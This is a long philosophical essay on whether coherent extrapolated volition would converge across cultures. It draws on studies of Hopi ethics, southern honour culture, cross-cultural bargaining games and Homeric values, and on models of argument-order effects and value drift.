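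Most of the 2004 text favours extrapolating particular people. Yudkowsky meant the machine to model individual minds, perhaps from a complete readout of each person's brain state, though he thought a much cruder approximation might be enough. The clauses about knowing more and becoming the people we wished we were start from Fred's own beliefs and hopes, and "had grown up farther together" adds his culture.

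Other passages fit the species reading better. Yudkowsky writes of "a volition of the human species", and says that people rely on a shared emotional psychology without noticing it. He also worries that if a machine extrapolated a six-month-old's mind in isolation, the result might never resemble a human adult, because the plan for an adult is in the genes and the parents' expectations and not yet in the child's mind. The paper proposes an "idealized generic human" only as a fallback, in case the first attempt shows that most people's volitions are selfish or cruel.

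The clause "where our wishes cohere" refers to what the results have in common after each person is extrapolated. It therefore doesn't favour the species reading, which also keeps what people share but removes their differences before the extrapolation starts. Arbital's later summary also begins with the people who currently exist, and gives not being turned into paperclips as an example of something nearly all of them might want.

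Under the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", people can ask the machine to leave out some of what their culture gave them. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky imagines a man called Bob who no longer considers his Christian upbringing a valid influence, but whose weighing of the arguments about abortion is still affected by it without his noticing. A machine could discount that influence. But another man might be grateful for the same upbringing and want it to count, and the upbringing partly shapes what each man thinks of it.

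A reader once asked Yudkowsky about a father who wants his daughter circumcised. Yudkowsky said he would aim for a procedure able to cross gaps as wide as the one between Archimedes and the modern world, but he left open whether Archimedes could cross that gap by thinking in isolation. He answered that we should at least imagine the father knowing all the lives his daughter might lead as if he had lived them himself, and allowed that even this might not give him full empathy with her. So on Yudkowsky's account, a father with the ordinary human capacity for empathy might have that knowledge and still not feel for his daughter as we would hope.

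### Morality without a separate core

Writing m as D(h, c) suggests that culture adds something to a human core that already has its own wants. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject this kind of picture in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. Citing Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, they describe the view that a society has a deep, perhaps hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse, so that all disagreement ultimately comes from misunderstanding. They think societies work despite differences "that cannot be argued away" because societies have ways of settling conflicts.

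One of these is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which people learn from precedent and from one another's approval and disapproval. It covers even small matters, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. It varies with culture and role, and it is often arbitrary. Leibo and colleagues call it "thick", a term from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who used it for morality bound up with a particular way of life. On this view, if we took away a Greek's customs to find out what he wanted apart from them, we might not have enough left to answer a moral question.

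The criticism is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent. The disagreements we can observe, such as the one over monogamy, are also between people who lack full information. Arbitrary rules are often the easiest to reconcile. An ancient Greek and a modern person might stand at different distances from a stranger because neither wants to offend. Once they knew each other's rules, each could follow the other's when visiting.

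Other customs are harder to separate from what people care about. At the end of the *Iliad*, the Trojans burn Hector's body on a pyre. Suppose a Trojan wants the same for his father, and we tell him everything about how other peoples treat their dead. He might be content for his father to have one of their funerals, among people who understood what it meant. In that case he wanted the pyre as a way to honour his father, which someone from a very different culture could also want to do. Or he might understand the alternatives perfectly and still feel that without the fire he had failed his father. The pyre would then be part of what he wants for its own sake. The view of Leibo and colleagues fits this second response better, and psychological unity does not rule it out, because the same human capacity for grief and loyalty could produce either response.

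## What differences between human societies show

Archaic Greeks and modern people disagree about slavery, revenge and much else. Such a disagreement is evidence of different extrapolated volitions only if it would persist once both sides knew the facts, reasoned well and were not biased by self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021, revised March 2026) calls a disagreement *radical* if it would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope for. Philosophers usually count self-interest as a distortion because they want to know whether there is a moral truth to find. Yudkowsky's procedure would make people less selfish only if they wished to be, so more disagreements might persist under it.

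Because nobody can observe people reflecting in ideal circumstances, researchers take an actual disagreement and try to rule out the ordinary explanations for it. Suppose, to simplify, that a disagreement has exactly one of four causes: different beliefs about the facts, self-interest, poor reasoning, or a basic difference in what people care about. If we have no idea which, we can give each a probability of 1/4. If interviews rule out different beliefs, the probability of each remaining cause rises to 1/3. If we can also rule out self-interest, poor reasoning and a basic difference each rise to 1/2. Poor reasoning is the hardest to rule out, because we would have to know what people would think after reasoning well.

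### Birds on strings

Richard Brandt, whose test for rational desires came up earlier, tried to rule out one of these explanations. Most anthropologists of his time had not recorded how far a people's moral views depended on their religion or other beliefs about the world, so Brandt did his own study of the Hopi people of the American Southwest, which he published in 1954.

As Doris and Stich (2012) recount in *As a Matter of Fact*, Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. An informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why the Hopi tolerated this when many white Americans would not, but he found none. The Hopi did not think birds were insensitive to pain, or that animals who suffered would be rewarded in an afterlife. They seemed to consider animals closer to human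 beings than the average white American did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude", though he warned that ethnography rarely allows much confidence on such a point.

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams doubts that we can conclude even this much. She argues that an act takes its meaning from the culture around it, so we can't be sure a Hopi and an outsider are judging the same thing when they judge the children's game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* replies that if interviews and observation are that unreliable, they can't show that cultures agree, either. That seems right, and Brandt did ask the obvious questions.

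But he asked only what people believed. His own ideal conditions also required them to be vividly aware of the facts, and someone can believe that a bird feels pain without ever having dwelt on it. This is also true of the white Americans, many of whom ate chickens. If both groups pictured an animal's suffering as clearly as possible, either might change its mind, and nobody knows whether their views would end up closer together.

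### Honour in the American South

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied a disagreement between people who share a language, a government and most of their beliefs. In their 1996 account, many white people in the American South belong to a *culture of honour*, in which a man must answer an insult, with violence if necessary, or others will think him weak. They argue that such cultures tend to develop among herders, whose animals are easy to steal and who often live where no police can help them. Many early white settlers of the South came from herding regions of Britain.

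Nisbett and Cohen had evidence that white men in the South were more likely than white men elsewhere to be involved in killings that grew out of arguments, but not in killings during robberies. In surveys, white southerners were more likely to call violence "extremely justified" after various affronts. The researchers also wrote to hundreds of employers as an invented job applicant, a hardworking 27-year-old man with a criminal conviction. In some letters he had killed a man who claimed in a bar to be sleeping with his fiancée and then challenged him to fight. In others he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Judging by the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but employers in both regions treated the thief alike.

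In a laboratory experiment at the University of Michigan, a man working with the researchers bumped into students in a corridor and swore at them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, then rose by about 80 per cent in southern students and about 35 per cent in northern students. The northern students' rise was roughly the same as that of students who were not insulted.

The philosophers John Doris, Stephen Stich and Alexandra Plakias think this disagreement would probably persist under ideal conditions. Doris and Stich consider ways to explain it away. Southerners don't seem to be making exceptions for themselves, since the employers were excusing a stranger. The two regions presumably agree on the facts, including what counts as an insult. There is no sign that southerners' reasoning is impaired. If southerners became vividly aware of how much violence their code causes, they might give it up, but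 they might also say that honour is worth the violence. Doris and Stich believe that anyone who expects them to give it up needs to argue for that. Smyth (2021) goes further and argues that ignorance of non-moral facts will almost never explain away the kind of moral diversity that should worry anyone who believes in objective moral truth.

Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser object that northerners and southerners may both disapprove of violence after an insult and differ only in how strongly. A similar objection could apply to an unpublished study by Kaiping Peng and colleagues, which Fitzpatrick (2014) describes in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*. American and Chinese students read about officials who framed an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. The Americans tended to say the officials had done wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say the officials had done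 right and blamed the townspeople for the man's punishment. The two groups gave similar answers to questions about who would suffer. Fitzpatrick suggests that both valued individual liberty and social harmony but weighed them differently.

This might reassure someone who believes in moral truth and wants people to agree on basic values. It is much less reassuring about whether extrapolated volitions would agree, since the duelling societies X and Y disagreed about blunted swords only because they weighed the same two values differently.

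Fitzpatrick's main reply is more damaging. He draws on evidence that people absorb most of their moral norms from those around them and apply them through fast, automatic intuitions. People may condemn sex between consenting siblings, for example, without being able to say why. Believers in moral truth claimed only that people's views would converge after long and systematic reflection, which the employers and students had not done. A rise in a student's cortisol after an insult is especially weak evidence of what that student would think after a year of considering whether insults matter. Fitzpatrick doesn't claim that people would converge, only that Doris and his colleagues need to do more to show that they wouldn't.

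Nisbett and Cohen's own theory of how honour cultures begin allows that information could make a difference. If a herder wants to look dangerous only to protect his sheep from thieves, he has no reason to keep doing so once he has no sheep and can rely on the police. The southern code outlived the herds, which could mean that people had come to value honour for its own sake, or that few of them had ever asked what it was for. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) criticises the theory that honour works as a deterrent. If that theory is wrong, we have less reason to expect the code to lapse when theft is no longer a threat.

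### Accidents and omissions

Societies differ in how strongly people judge that deliberate harm is worse than accidental harm, and that killing is worse than letting die. Many people in Western countries think both judgments are obvious.

Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser found that rural Mayan people in the Mexican state of Chiapas did not judge harmful actions to be worse than failures to act that caused the same harm. Nearby urban Mayans and Western internet users did. The villagers and the townspeople had much the same ancestry, so the difference seems more likely to come from their ways of life than from anything inborn. More reflection might not lead the villagers to adopt the townspeople's view, since utilitarian philosophers have reflected on the question a good deal and agree with the villagers.

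*Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compares eight small-scale societies of foragers, herders and gardeners with two Western communities, one urban and one rural. The researchers told 322 people short stories about someone who took another person's property, struck somebody or poisoned a water supply, either on purpose or by accident, and asked how bad the act was. According to the news site Medical Xpress (2016), people in all ten societies gave some weight to intentions and circumstances, and the two Western communities gave them the most. Barrett and colleagues report that in some cases intentions made no difference. They suggest that the Western pattern may be a fairly recent product of culture rather than an inherent feature of human moral judgment.

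Even so, the people who gave little weight to intentions in these stories may not have been indifferent to intentions. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, studied attitudes to incest in Madagascar, where people expect catastrophe to follow even if the couple did not know they were related. The whole community has to repair the damage, and innocent people may suffer. People there understood that the couple might not be to blame, although their response to incest seems to ignore intention. They were also thinking about a more troubling question, what society would be like if people did such things.

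Part of this difference is a disagreement about facts. If the Malagasy villagers learned that unwitting incest doesn't cause catastrophes, they would no longer need to protect themselves from them. Someone who thinks a poisoned well is equally bad whether or not anyone meant to poison it may be judging the result, since the people who drink from it get just as ill. People from different societies might agree more than they seem to if they were asked about the result and the person separately. They could still disagree about how harshly to treat a careless man.

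Some differences between societies may come from influences that people would disown. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies generally condemned a wrong less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority considered it acceptable. Suppose people in one village excuse a beating because their headman approved it, and people in the next village condemn the same beating because theirs did not. If both learned how much their headmen had swayed them, some would want to set that influence aside, but others might think a headman's judgment ought to count.

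### Bargaining and cooperation

People's beliefs and values are particularly hard to separate in what they do with money. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, had people in fifteen small-scale societies play the *ultimatum game*. One player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another. If the second player refuses the offer, neither gets anything. In all, 564 pairs played anonymously, each for at least a local day's wage.

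The average offer from university students is usually between 40 and 45 per cent. The Machiguenga, who clear and plant gardens in the Peruvian Amazon, offered an average of 26 per cent. The Lamalera, who hunt whales off an Indonesian island, offered an average of 57 per cent. Responders also differed. Machiguenga responders refused only one offer below 30 per cent, although more than three-quarters of the offers were that low. The Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, refused 24 per cent of all offers. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half almost as often as they refused lower ones.

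A player who isn't generous may still make a high offer because he expects people to refuse a low one. Suppose two players each have 100 coins and both want only to keep as many as possible. One expects people to accept anything, so he offers 1 coin. The other expects them to refuse anything below 40, so he offers 40. To test this explanation, Henrich and colleagues estimated which offer would have earned proposers the most, given how often responders in their society refused. In every society where they could make the estimate, the average offer was higher than the estimated best offer. A proposer who was very afraid of a refusal might still offer more than this, but the researchers thought that self-interest alone could not explain the offers in several of the groups.

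Groups made higher offers where people traded more in markets and gained more from working together. Players often seemed to treat the game like something familiar from daily life. In much of New Guinea, for example, accepting a large gift puts a person in debt, which may be why the Au and Gnau turned down generous offers. If they fully understood that an anonymous stranger could never collect the debt, they might accept. It is less clear what information would change how the Machiguenga played, since they apparently didn't think a stranger owed them half.

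The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues looked for agreement instead. Curry's theory is that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. The researchers searched the ethnographic records of sixty societies for moral judgments of these behaviours. According to the summary in *Trust and Cooperation*, the records almost always mentioned them and described them positively.

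Curry's team counted 962 such judgments, and all but one were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk islands in the Pacific, where people could admire a man for stealing openly, because it showed that he was not afraid of the owner. Here bravery conflicted with respect for property, and both are on Curry's list. The study is good evidence that two societies picked at random will share many of their motives, as we would expect if human beings share their basic psychology. But Curry and his colleagues recorded whether people approved of each behaviour, not what they did when two of them conflicted. Homer's Greeks would easily have passed this test, because they praised courage, loyalty, generosity to guests and a fair division of the spoils, but they also sacked cities and enslaved the women.

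### History and reflection

The psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported in 2024 that the values of different societies had grown further apart between 1981 and 2022, based on World Values Survey answers from 76 countries. The divergence was greatest on questions of tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from much of the rest of the world. Australians, for instance, became less likely to say that children should learn obedience, while Pakistanis became more likely to. These results don't support the hope that reflection would lead all societies to the same values.

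The lack of convergence between societies' values is only weak evidence about their extrapolated volitions, and convergence would have been weak evidence too. This is because people's values change as they get richer, move to cities, watch new television programmes and live under new governments, and only some of these changes have anything to do with better information or arguments.

Two participants in an online discussion disagreed about this while considering whether it would have been a disaster if the ancient Romans had locked in their values forever. One thought Roman values were not stable under reflection, and compared the Romans to a five-year-old who commits for life to the job he wants when he grows up. This participant would have been happy to lock in the Romans' *extrapolated* values, because they probably wouldn't differ much from anyone else's, but admitted the argument was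 "extremely handwavy".

The other participant took this to mean that Roman values must have been unstable because modern Romans have different ones, and replied that historical change is nothing like a person's reflection. If country A conquers country B, the people of B may hold A's values a hundred years later, but this doesn't show what a citizen of B would have concluded by thinking before the conquest. The participant also expected people from different periods and cultures to have quite different extrapolated values. If a procedure always produced the values of modern Western liberals, the participant would suspect that its designers had built those values in.

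The first participant then clarified that they meant only that an extrapolated Rome would not have the values of ancient Rome. They added that any society that lasts long enough will probably come to regret having locked in the morality of an earlier age. The reply about conquest also applies here, since the people who regret it may be descendants with new values. Even if a reflective Roman would have given up gladiatorial games, it doesn't follow that he would have ended up with our values. Similarly, we can be almost certain that the five-year-old will change his mind about becoming a train driver without knowing what job he will choose.

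Experiments in deliberation come closer to reflection because they are designed to give people information and arguments. In September 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together in Dallas for a long weekend. The voters read briefings checked by experts from both sides, talked in small mixed groups and questioned specialists. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most. Afterwards, about half as many Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to come legally, and Democrats were less keen on some expensive new programmes.

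An experiment in Colorado in 2005 had the opposite result. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited about sixty people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs and had them discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group contained people from only one city. After the discussions, the Boulder participants were more liberal than before, and the Colorado Springs participants were more conservative.

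The voters in Dallas had balanced briefings and opponents to talk to, and the people in Colorado had neither, so we can't tell how much of the contrast came from the information and how much from whom people talked to. This distinction matters for Yudkowsky's condition that people "had grown up farther together". The views of two societies that reflected separately might move further apart, as they did in Boulder and Colorado Springs, although extrapolation would give each society the other's best arguments. Both experiments were also short and mostly concerned policies. People can change their minds about an immigration rule because they have learned what it does, without changing any of their terminal values.

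### The archaic Greeks

We can't interview the ancient Greeks, and scholars disagree about how different they were from us. In the online discussion that started from Homer's values, one participant recommended Friedrich Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). Nietzsche thought that ancient nobles called themselves "good", meaning strong, high-born and fortunate, and called common people "bad", meaning low, without blaming them for it. He thought the weak invented "evil" because they resented the powerful, and made virtues of their own meekness and patience. The participant illustrated the difference between "bad" and "evil" with sport, where someone who keeps to the rules can be bad but not evil. The comparison is meant to help us imagine judging people only by how good they are at life.

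Another participant objected that many modern people judge one another in just this way. If so, the disagreement exists within our own society as well as between us and the Greeks. Nietzsche's history is also speculative, but if it were true, full information might change us more than it would change the Greeks. A modern person who learned that their idea of evil had grown out of envy might decide to give it up.

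The classical scholar A. W. H. Adkins argued in more detail in *Merit and Responsibility* (1960) that Homeric society kept its most powerful words of praise for success, above all in war. The *agathos*, or good man, had high birth and the strength to defend his household. Fairness and self-restraint counted for less. Agamemnon, the commander of the Greeks, takes the captive woman Briseis from Achilles. Adkins says that an *agathos* might well do this without ceasing to be one, and that being an *agathos* even gave him some claim to do it.

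Dover (1983), in *The Portrayal of Moral Evaluation in Greek Poetry*, thinks Adkins paid too much attention to a few words and too little to why Homer's characters say them. When Nestor tells Agamemnon not to take Briseis, "*agathos* though you are", he is being polite to a powerful man while objecting to his plan. He could hardly object if an *agathos* could do no wrong. In the *Odyssey*, Mentor bitterly reproaches the people of Ithaca for letting Penelope's suitors consume the wealth of a king who had been kind to them. He uses none of the words Adkins studied, but he is obviously condemning their ingratitude. Adkins writes that Odysseus killed the suitors for the sake of his *arete*, his excellence. Dover had always assumed that Odysseus killed them for the same reasons that would have moved Dover himself: they had plotted against his son, pestered his wife and eaten his food.

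I think Dover is right that Homer's characters care about much more than success. But his example also shows that people can share a motive and still disagree about what it justifies. Most of us understand why Odysseus was angry, but would still not want him to kill more than a hundred men for it, or to have twelve slave women hanged afterwards for sleeping with them. The evidence also comes from poems, whose authors chose extreme situations and wrote speeches to fit those situations.

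Some of the differences between us and the ancient Greeks would probably disappear with full information. In the *Iliad*, the Greeks return a priest's daughter because they believe that Apollo sent the plague that struck their army. Later Greeks thought that a killer, even an unwilling one, could pollute a whole city. They would have had less reason to drive him out if they had known how disease spreads. Greek parents sometimes abandoned newborns, and many might have stopped if they had known about contraception and had enough food. If so, their concerns were similar to ours, but they lived in different circumstances.

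Slavery is harder to classify. Aristotle, writing in the fourth century BC, remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. An owner who wanted slaves only for the cloth might lose interest in them once he knew about power looms, but one who also enjoyed being a master would still have a motive for keeping them. The Greeks also had some of the ideas needed to argue against slavery. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, staged in 458 BC, the king asks his wife to treat his captive Cassandra gently, because the gods look kindly on a mild master and nobody chooses to be a slave. Dover points out that Agamemnon has his own reasons for saying this, since Cassandra is his concubine. The speech, which is about how to treat slaves, shows only that a Greek audience would have recognised the thought.

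The love of glory might last longest. In the *Iliad*, Achilles chooses to stay at Troy, die young and be famous forever rather than go home and live a long life. In the *Odyssey*, he has the information he lacked when he chose. Odysseus meets him among the dead and congratulates him on his power there, but Achilles says he would rather be alive as a poor man's hired labourer than rule over all the dead. Then he asks whether his son has become a leading fighter, and he walks away delighted when Odysseus tells him how many men his son has killed.

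## Whether the order of reflection and the facts themselves are really the same

In the *Odyssey*, the dead Achilles knows something about death that no living person does, and it changes what he says he would choose. Before we compare an ancient Greek's extrapolated volition with our own, we should check whether both of us could have the same information, and whether the order in which we learn it matters.

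### The same value in famine and in plenty

Two villages of eighty people both believe in feeding travellers as long as no villager starves for it. Each person needs one sack of grain to get through the winter. When fifteen travellers reach the first village, it has a hundred sacks and takes them all in. The second village has only eighty sacks after a bad harvest, so it sends fifteen travellers away, perhaps to die. Both villages are following the same rule, though a visitor might call one generous and the other heartless.

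To compare what the villages want, we need to know their *policies*, meaning what each would do in every circumstance it might face. We could ask each village what it would do with the other's barn. If the second village would take in fifteen travellers once it had a hundred sacks, the villages want the same thing, but if it would still send them away, they want different things.

Circumstances can also hide a difference in values. During a famine, both villages want grain most. After a few good harvests, one may spend its surplus on a temple and the other on a bathhouse. Forethought notes that people with very different worldviews agree about the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but still expects only very limited kinds of convergence. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them and still have very different purposes.

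*Value evolution*, an essay on LessWrong, attributes much of what we call moral progress to changes in circumstances. It claims that skill in combat was the greatest virtue in most societies until the twentieth century, when modern weapons made war too costly a way to get rich or settle disputes. It also doubts that reflection ended American slavery, and points to the North's many textile mills. A commenter asks how people in the past could have fed everyone without slaves, or entertained them without gladiators, and thinks people accepted many such practices because they saw no other solution to a worse problem.

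This explanation fits slavery better than it fits gladiators, because Romans had other entertainments. A rumour that there would be gladiators ruined a performance of Terence's play *The Mother-in-Law*. If people leave a comedy to watch men fight, they probably like something about the fighting. Many of them might still have preferred a good film, but we have no way to test that.

In extrapolation, people learn about other circumstances without living in them. An ancient Greek who learns how a power loom works still lives in a town without one. He might want his own town to keep its slaves until somebody builds the looms, but want towns like ours, which already have looms, to free theirs. We might agree with him about towns like ours but think his town should free its slaves at once and make do with less cloth.

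New facts can also change what people say they want for its own sake. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Bob's idea of what makes something a person depends partly on a confusion about consciousness. If he were fully informed, he would no longer appeal to "the beginning of life" and would state a different general rule about what matters in itself. We could say that his values have changed, or that he has found a better description of what he already cared about. Either way, setting aside the stated ends that are obviously means doesn't tell us which of the others a society would keep if it were fully informed.

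### What one mind can take in

So far we have treated full information as a single body of facts that could be given to anybody. That is reasonable for facts about looms and harvests, but less so for facts about what it is like to be a slave or a warrior, which a person may be able to learn only by living as one.

David Sobel raised this problem in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). Suppose a person tries to compare all the lives open to him by living them one after another and remembering each. What some of these lives are like depends on not knowing about the others. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what other ways of life are available. Someone who takes up Amish life with memories of a hundred other lives can't find out what it is like to live it without those memories.

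We could instead wipe the person's memory before each life and restore all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts this would work either. Someone who suddenly recovered memories of a vast number of lifetimes might be unable to compare them. He might also see his original self as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury and conclude that such a person would be better off dead, which would be an odd basis for deciding what is good for him.

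Connie Rosati similarly argues in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that what a life is like depends on the character, abilities and tastes of the person living it. A man who loves fighting and a man who dreads it experience a battle differently. To know both experiences, one mind would have to take on both characters, and the character it ended with would colour its memory of the other experience. Rosati also asks why an actual person should accept the judgment of somebody so altered.

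If Sobel and Rosati are right, a Greek and a modern person could read the same complete library and still not be equally informed about the same things. Let G(F, m) stand for what a mind with starting motives m can take in from the facts F. Extrapolation would then give

E(m, G(F, m), A, r)

and the starting motives would affect the result twice, once through what people want and once through what they can grasp. When a lover of glory imagines Achilles' choice, he may notice the fame that lasts forever, while we notice the young man who will be dead within the year.

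This matters less where a rough idea of another life is enough. A slave-owner who believes his slaves are content can learn that he is wrong without perfect acquaintance with their lives. He may need an acquaintance closer to perfect before he can weigh their misery against his own comfort, and then it is doubtful that everyone could have the same information.

Knowing everything might also remove some of the wants we are trying to extrapolate. If someone wants to explore the world, a version of them who already knows every place has nothing left to explore. A commenter on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* answers that we should ask the informed version what the uninformed one ought to want. People often recommend a film they enjoyed without wanting to see it again. The commenter's reply seems a good answer to this problem, and it resembles Peter Railton's version of the ideal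 adviser, but it relies on an adviser who remembers what not knowing was like.

An extrapolation procedure that works with anything like a human mind also has to decide which facts to present. One participant in an online discussion thought that hearing a hundred heartwarming stories would make them care more about others, and that hearing a hundred stories of people treating one another badly would make them care less. All two hundred stories could be true, but if nobody can keep them all in mind at once, how much a person cares about others depends largely on which ones they heard most recently.

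### Which argument comes first

In 2008 a commenter called Marcello objected that extrapolation might not give a definite answer even for one person. The order in which we hear arguments, and our mood at the time, could influence which ones we come to trust. A person who hears an argument for mercy just after being robbed may dismiss it, and then judge later arguments by standards he would not otherwise have adopted.

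We can see how this might work with two invented arguments, both admissible by whatever test we use. Suppose a woman's concern for strangers is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Argument Q is a story about a stranger who resembles her brother, and it adds 0.2 to her concern. Argument P appeals to consistency and moves her concern halfway to 1, but it has no effect on anyone whose concern is below 0.5. Each argument can change her concern only once.

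- Q, then P: 0.4 → 0.6 → 0.8
- P, then Q: 0.4 → 0.4 → 0.6

She has heard the same two arguments in both cases, and neither contains a mistake. In the second case, P came before she was ready for it. If she now hears P again, her concern goes from 0.6 to 0.8, and the order no longer matters. A procedure could remove many order effects by repeating the arguments that failed the first time.

Defenders of CEV reply more generally that order effects are themselves facts, so a fully informed person would know about them. Most people don't like the idea that their values depend on who happened to speak first, so they would keep reflecting until they reached values that didn't. The participant who made this reply offered it only as a hypothesis.

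More reflection helps the woman who hears P too early, since she can see what went wrong and correct it. But suppose that reflection itself pushes people towards extremes. Each year, anyone whose concern is above 0.5 moves halfway to 1, and anyone below 0.5 moves halfway to 0. Twins both start at 0.4. One hears Q immediately, rises to 0.6, and then moves towards 1. The other reflects for a year first and falls to 0.2. Q then raises her only to 0.4, still below 0.5, so she sinks towards 0. P will never affect her, and more reflection widens the gap between the twins.

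If we tell the twins about the order effect, they may both understand it and still not want to correct it, because the first is glad she heard Q in time and the second is glad she didn't. They might have agreed on a remedy if we had asked them at 0.4, before either had changed. But they would have had to choose one, such as hearing Q first or averaging the two results, and they couldn't have worked out which order is best just from knowing that order matters.

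People's circumstances can affect how they respond to a fact. *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity*, an essay from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example that someone reminded of Aztec human sacrifice is more likely to become a moral relativist in an anthropology department than in a Baptist church. According to the essay, people usually move closer to a view the more often they hear it and the more time they spend with those who hold it, though this flexibility tends to decline with age.

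Declining flexibility could make an order effect permanent. Suppose a man's concern for strangers is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and he keeps hearing two arguments in turn, one pulling him towards 1 and the other towards 0. The first argument he hears moves him half the way, the next a quarter of the way, the next an eighth, and so on. If the argument for concern comes first, he goes to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.62, and settles near 0.58. If the other comes first, he settles near 0.42, and the gap remains however many times he hears both arguments. A procedure could keep him as flexible as he was in his youth, but that would be a further change to his mind, and he might not want it.

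### Several places to settle

The twins end up at different attractors, which is what a commenter in *Rationality Quotes November 2012* called the places where societies might settle. Another participant in that thread had described CEV as a "point attractor in the space of a society's moral attitudes", but thought it an open question whether such a point existed. A society's attitudes might instead cycle, for example if long periods of strict discipline made people value freedom and long periods of freedom made them value discipline. The society would then have no final view to extrapolate to.

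The commenter who proposed many attractors also thought that, for most pairs of human ideologies, some combination of arguments, evidence and experience would convert a randomly chosen follower of one to the other. Conversions often happen in both directions. If that remained true under full information, a person's final ideology would depend on which combination they encountered.

Someone else in the thread suggested measuring which of two ideologies is closer to humanity's CEV by comparing the fraction of each one's followers who convert to the other. Suppose A has a billion followers and B has a hundred. In one year, 160 people leave A for B, and 60 leave B for A. B has doubled, but the test counts against it because it lost 60 per cent of its original followers, while A lost almost none. A critic replied that this might only show who has the best missionaries. To learn anything about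 extrapolated volition, we would have to know which conversions would last once the converts had heard the other side's best arguments.

Even if there are few attractors, the facts and arguments aren't necessarily deciding the outcome. In a discussion of Stuart Armstrong's doubts about CEV, one participant said that if there are very few, the extrapolation process determines the result more than the starting values do. Another replied that having very few might mean objective morality exists. A third thought that if ten trillion moral starting points led to a thousand attractors, the process would be flawed. Someone asked why it would be, since most searches for a good solution have far fewer acceptable end points than starting points.

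That is a fair question if any of the thousand would be acceptable. But it doesn't support the claim that every society has the same extrapolated volition, because two societies could end at different ones. Societies that start close together will often share an attractor, but those near the edge of a basin may not, as the twins show. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* denies that human reflection has only one attractor. Nobody has counted them, so both that denial and the hope that there is only one are guesses.

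### Small steps that each look like an improvement

Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worried about where his own reflection might take him. He imagines starting out wanting to care more about other people. His second self becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals. The third sees no good reason to rank humans above other sentient creatures. The fourth finds sentience hard to define and extends his concern to everything alive. The fifth realises that viruses make it hard to separate living from non-living things, and decides to value whatever is worthwhile, including art and beauty. The sixth finds beauty everywhere and values everything. The seventh is so distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks that he decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

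Armstrong does not predict that this would happen, and says that his reflection might equally leave him indifferent to everything. He argues that you can trust the person you want to be to do the right things without trusting that person to want to become the right person. He does not count it in favor of his seventh self's values that they grew out of his own, since torture could also make him accept any values.

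Several readers thought the chain depended on bad reasoning. The fifth self resolves to value all worthwhile things, which amounts to valuing whatever is valuable, and a more intelligent Armstrong should notice that this is circular. A vague boundary around sentience also doesn't make all living things equally sentient. These are good objections to this chain, and a procedure that admits only correct arguments would presumably stop it. But they don't rule out a chain of better arguments that also ends somewhere the first self would hate.

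One commenter imagined showing the sequence to a young AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The person admits they aren't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make them a little smarter. The AI agrees and asks for a general rule about which upgrades are safe.

Another commenter proposed that the machine predict where each change would eventually lead, and make the change only if the person accepts that result now. This would protect Armstrong from his seventh self. The commenter saw that it would also keep a profound racist from ever becoming less racist, and suggested allowing only two or three steps at first as a compromise. Someone else compared Armstrong to a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give black people rights because women might be next. On this view, the first self shouldn't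 get to accept or reject the conclusion until he has followed all the arguments for it.

The Greeks face much the same choice. A slave-owner who can veto any conclusion he dislikes now will probably keep his slaves. If he can't, he may come to agree with us, but he may also reason his way to a conclusion that would horrify both us and his present self. A modern person who gives up the veto runs the same risk.

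A veto can prevent two societies from agreeing when they otherwise would. In one version of the duelling example, reflection moved every society's weight on honour towards 0.4. X started at 0.7 and Y at 0.3, and they ended up agreeing. If neither will accept a result more than 0.1 from its starting weight, Y still reaches 0.4, but X stops at 0.6, and they continue to disagree about some contests.

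### How a society can differ from itself

In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky uses the term *spread* for cases where someone's extrapolated volition becomes unpredictable, random or too hard to compute. For example, you might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The wish to be a better person can increase spread, because uncertainty about who you want to be affects many other decisions. It can also reduce spread, as when someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

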